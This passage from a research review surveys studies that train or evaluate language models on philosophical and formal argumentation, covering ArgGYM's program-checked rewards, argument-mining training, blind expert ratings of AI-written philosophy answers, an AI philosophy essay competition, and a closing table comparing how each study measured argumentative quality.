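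*ArgGYM* (2026) uses formal arguments, so it needs no judge model. Its problems involve conclusions that further information can overturn, as when someone infers that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin. A program works out which arguments defeat which, so it can check a model's answer exactly. Training with this reward raised a model's success on new problems from 20.4% to 53.3%. On tasks where the model had to construct a change to the set of arguments, success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%.

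Success with formal arguments carried over only partly to other tests. The trained model gained 5.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, but on a set of yes-or-no questions about this kind of reasoning it lost 2.0 points overall and 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions. A philosopher reading an essay also has to identify the premises and judge whether they are believable, which the program does not check.

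*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on *argument mining*, the task of finding claims and the evidence for them in scientific text. The reward combined four scores, including how well the model's reasoning matched its answer. The trained model beat commercial models on several tasks. A model must find an argument before it can judge it, but it can identify every premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument without picking out the one that contains the "ought".

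### Blind comparisons

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students each year from 2023 to 2025. The participants also rated answers to philosophical questions, some written by people and some by an AI. The answers were anonymous, which prevented participants from marking one down simply because an AI wrote it.

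Participants thought the AI was good at formal logic and at reproducing what philosophers have said, but consistently found it weak at originality and at reasoning through opposing views. By the end, they questioned whether it could do philosophy at all. The researchers say the ratings complement the interviews. The sample is small, though, and only the ratings were blind.

Other studies test whether readers can tell who wrote a text. According to the review *From Text to Discovery* (2026), experts could distinguish philosophical text by OpenAI's GPT-3 from text by professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett more often than chance, but less reliably than expected. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, people identified whether a person or a model had written a justification for a choice less than 75% of the time. Overall, they didn't agree more with one source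 than the other. A text can pass for a philosopher's by imitating vocabulary and tone, so these results are about appearance. They suggest that readers, like judge models, can't reliably judge an argument's quality by its source.

The *AI Philosophy Competition*, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley and funded by Forethought Research, will produce expert verdicts on whole essays written mainly by AI. Entrants may submit up to three, with a report on how they made them. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Herman Cappelen. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January. The competition has no human essays for comparison, so it can't show whether models write better philosophy than people. But if the organisers publish the essays and the judges' verdicts, researchers could check whether model judges prefer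 the same essays.

### What each study measured

None of these studies both trains a model on a judge's verdicts about philosophical or moral arguments and has experts rate that model's arguments. StoicLLM, the pair of small models trained to answer like Stoics, meets neither condition, because it learned from ancient texts and only model judges scored its answers.

| Study | Model trained | Source of the reward or verdict | Independent measure of argumentative quality |
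|---|---|---|---|
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | 4-billion-parameter policy that writes moral arguments | The policy itself, comparing pairs | None: the outside tests cover verdicts and advice |
| StoicLLM | Two small models that answer as Stoics | Stoic passages in training, three judge models in testing | None |
| Fine-tuned LMCA judge | A judge, not a policy | Expert ratings of critiques | Yes: expert ratings kept out of training |
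| *ArgGYM* | A policy that solves formal argument problems | A program | Yes, for formal arguments only |
| *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* | 3-billion-parameter model that finds arguments in scientific text | Four combined scores | None: the tasks test finding arguments |
| Drucker and Mahowald | None | Claude Opus 4.5 | Partly: five people rated 60 counterexamples, but no definitions |
| Ocampo and colleagues | None | 12 open models | Partly: one crowd-worker for each comparison |
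| Meng and colleagues | None | 16 philosophy scholars and students | Yes: blind ratings of whole answers |
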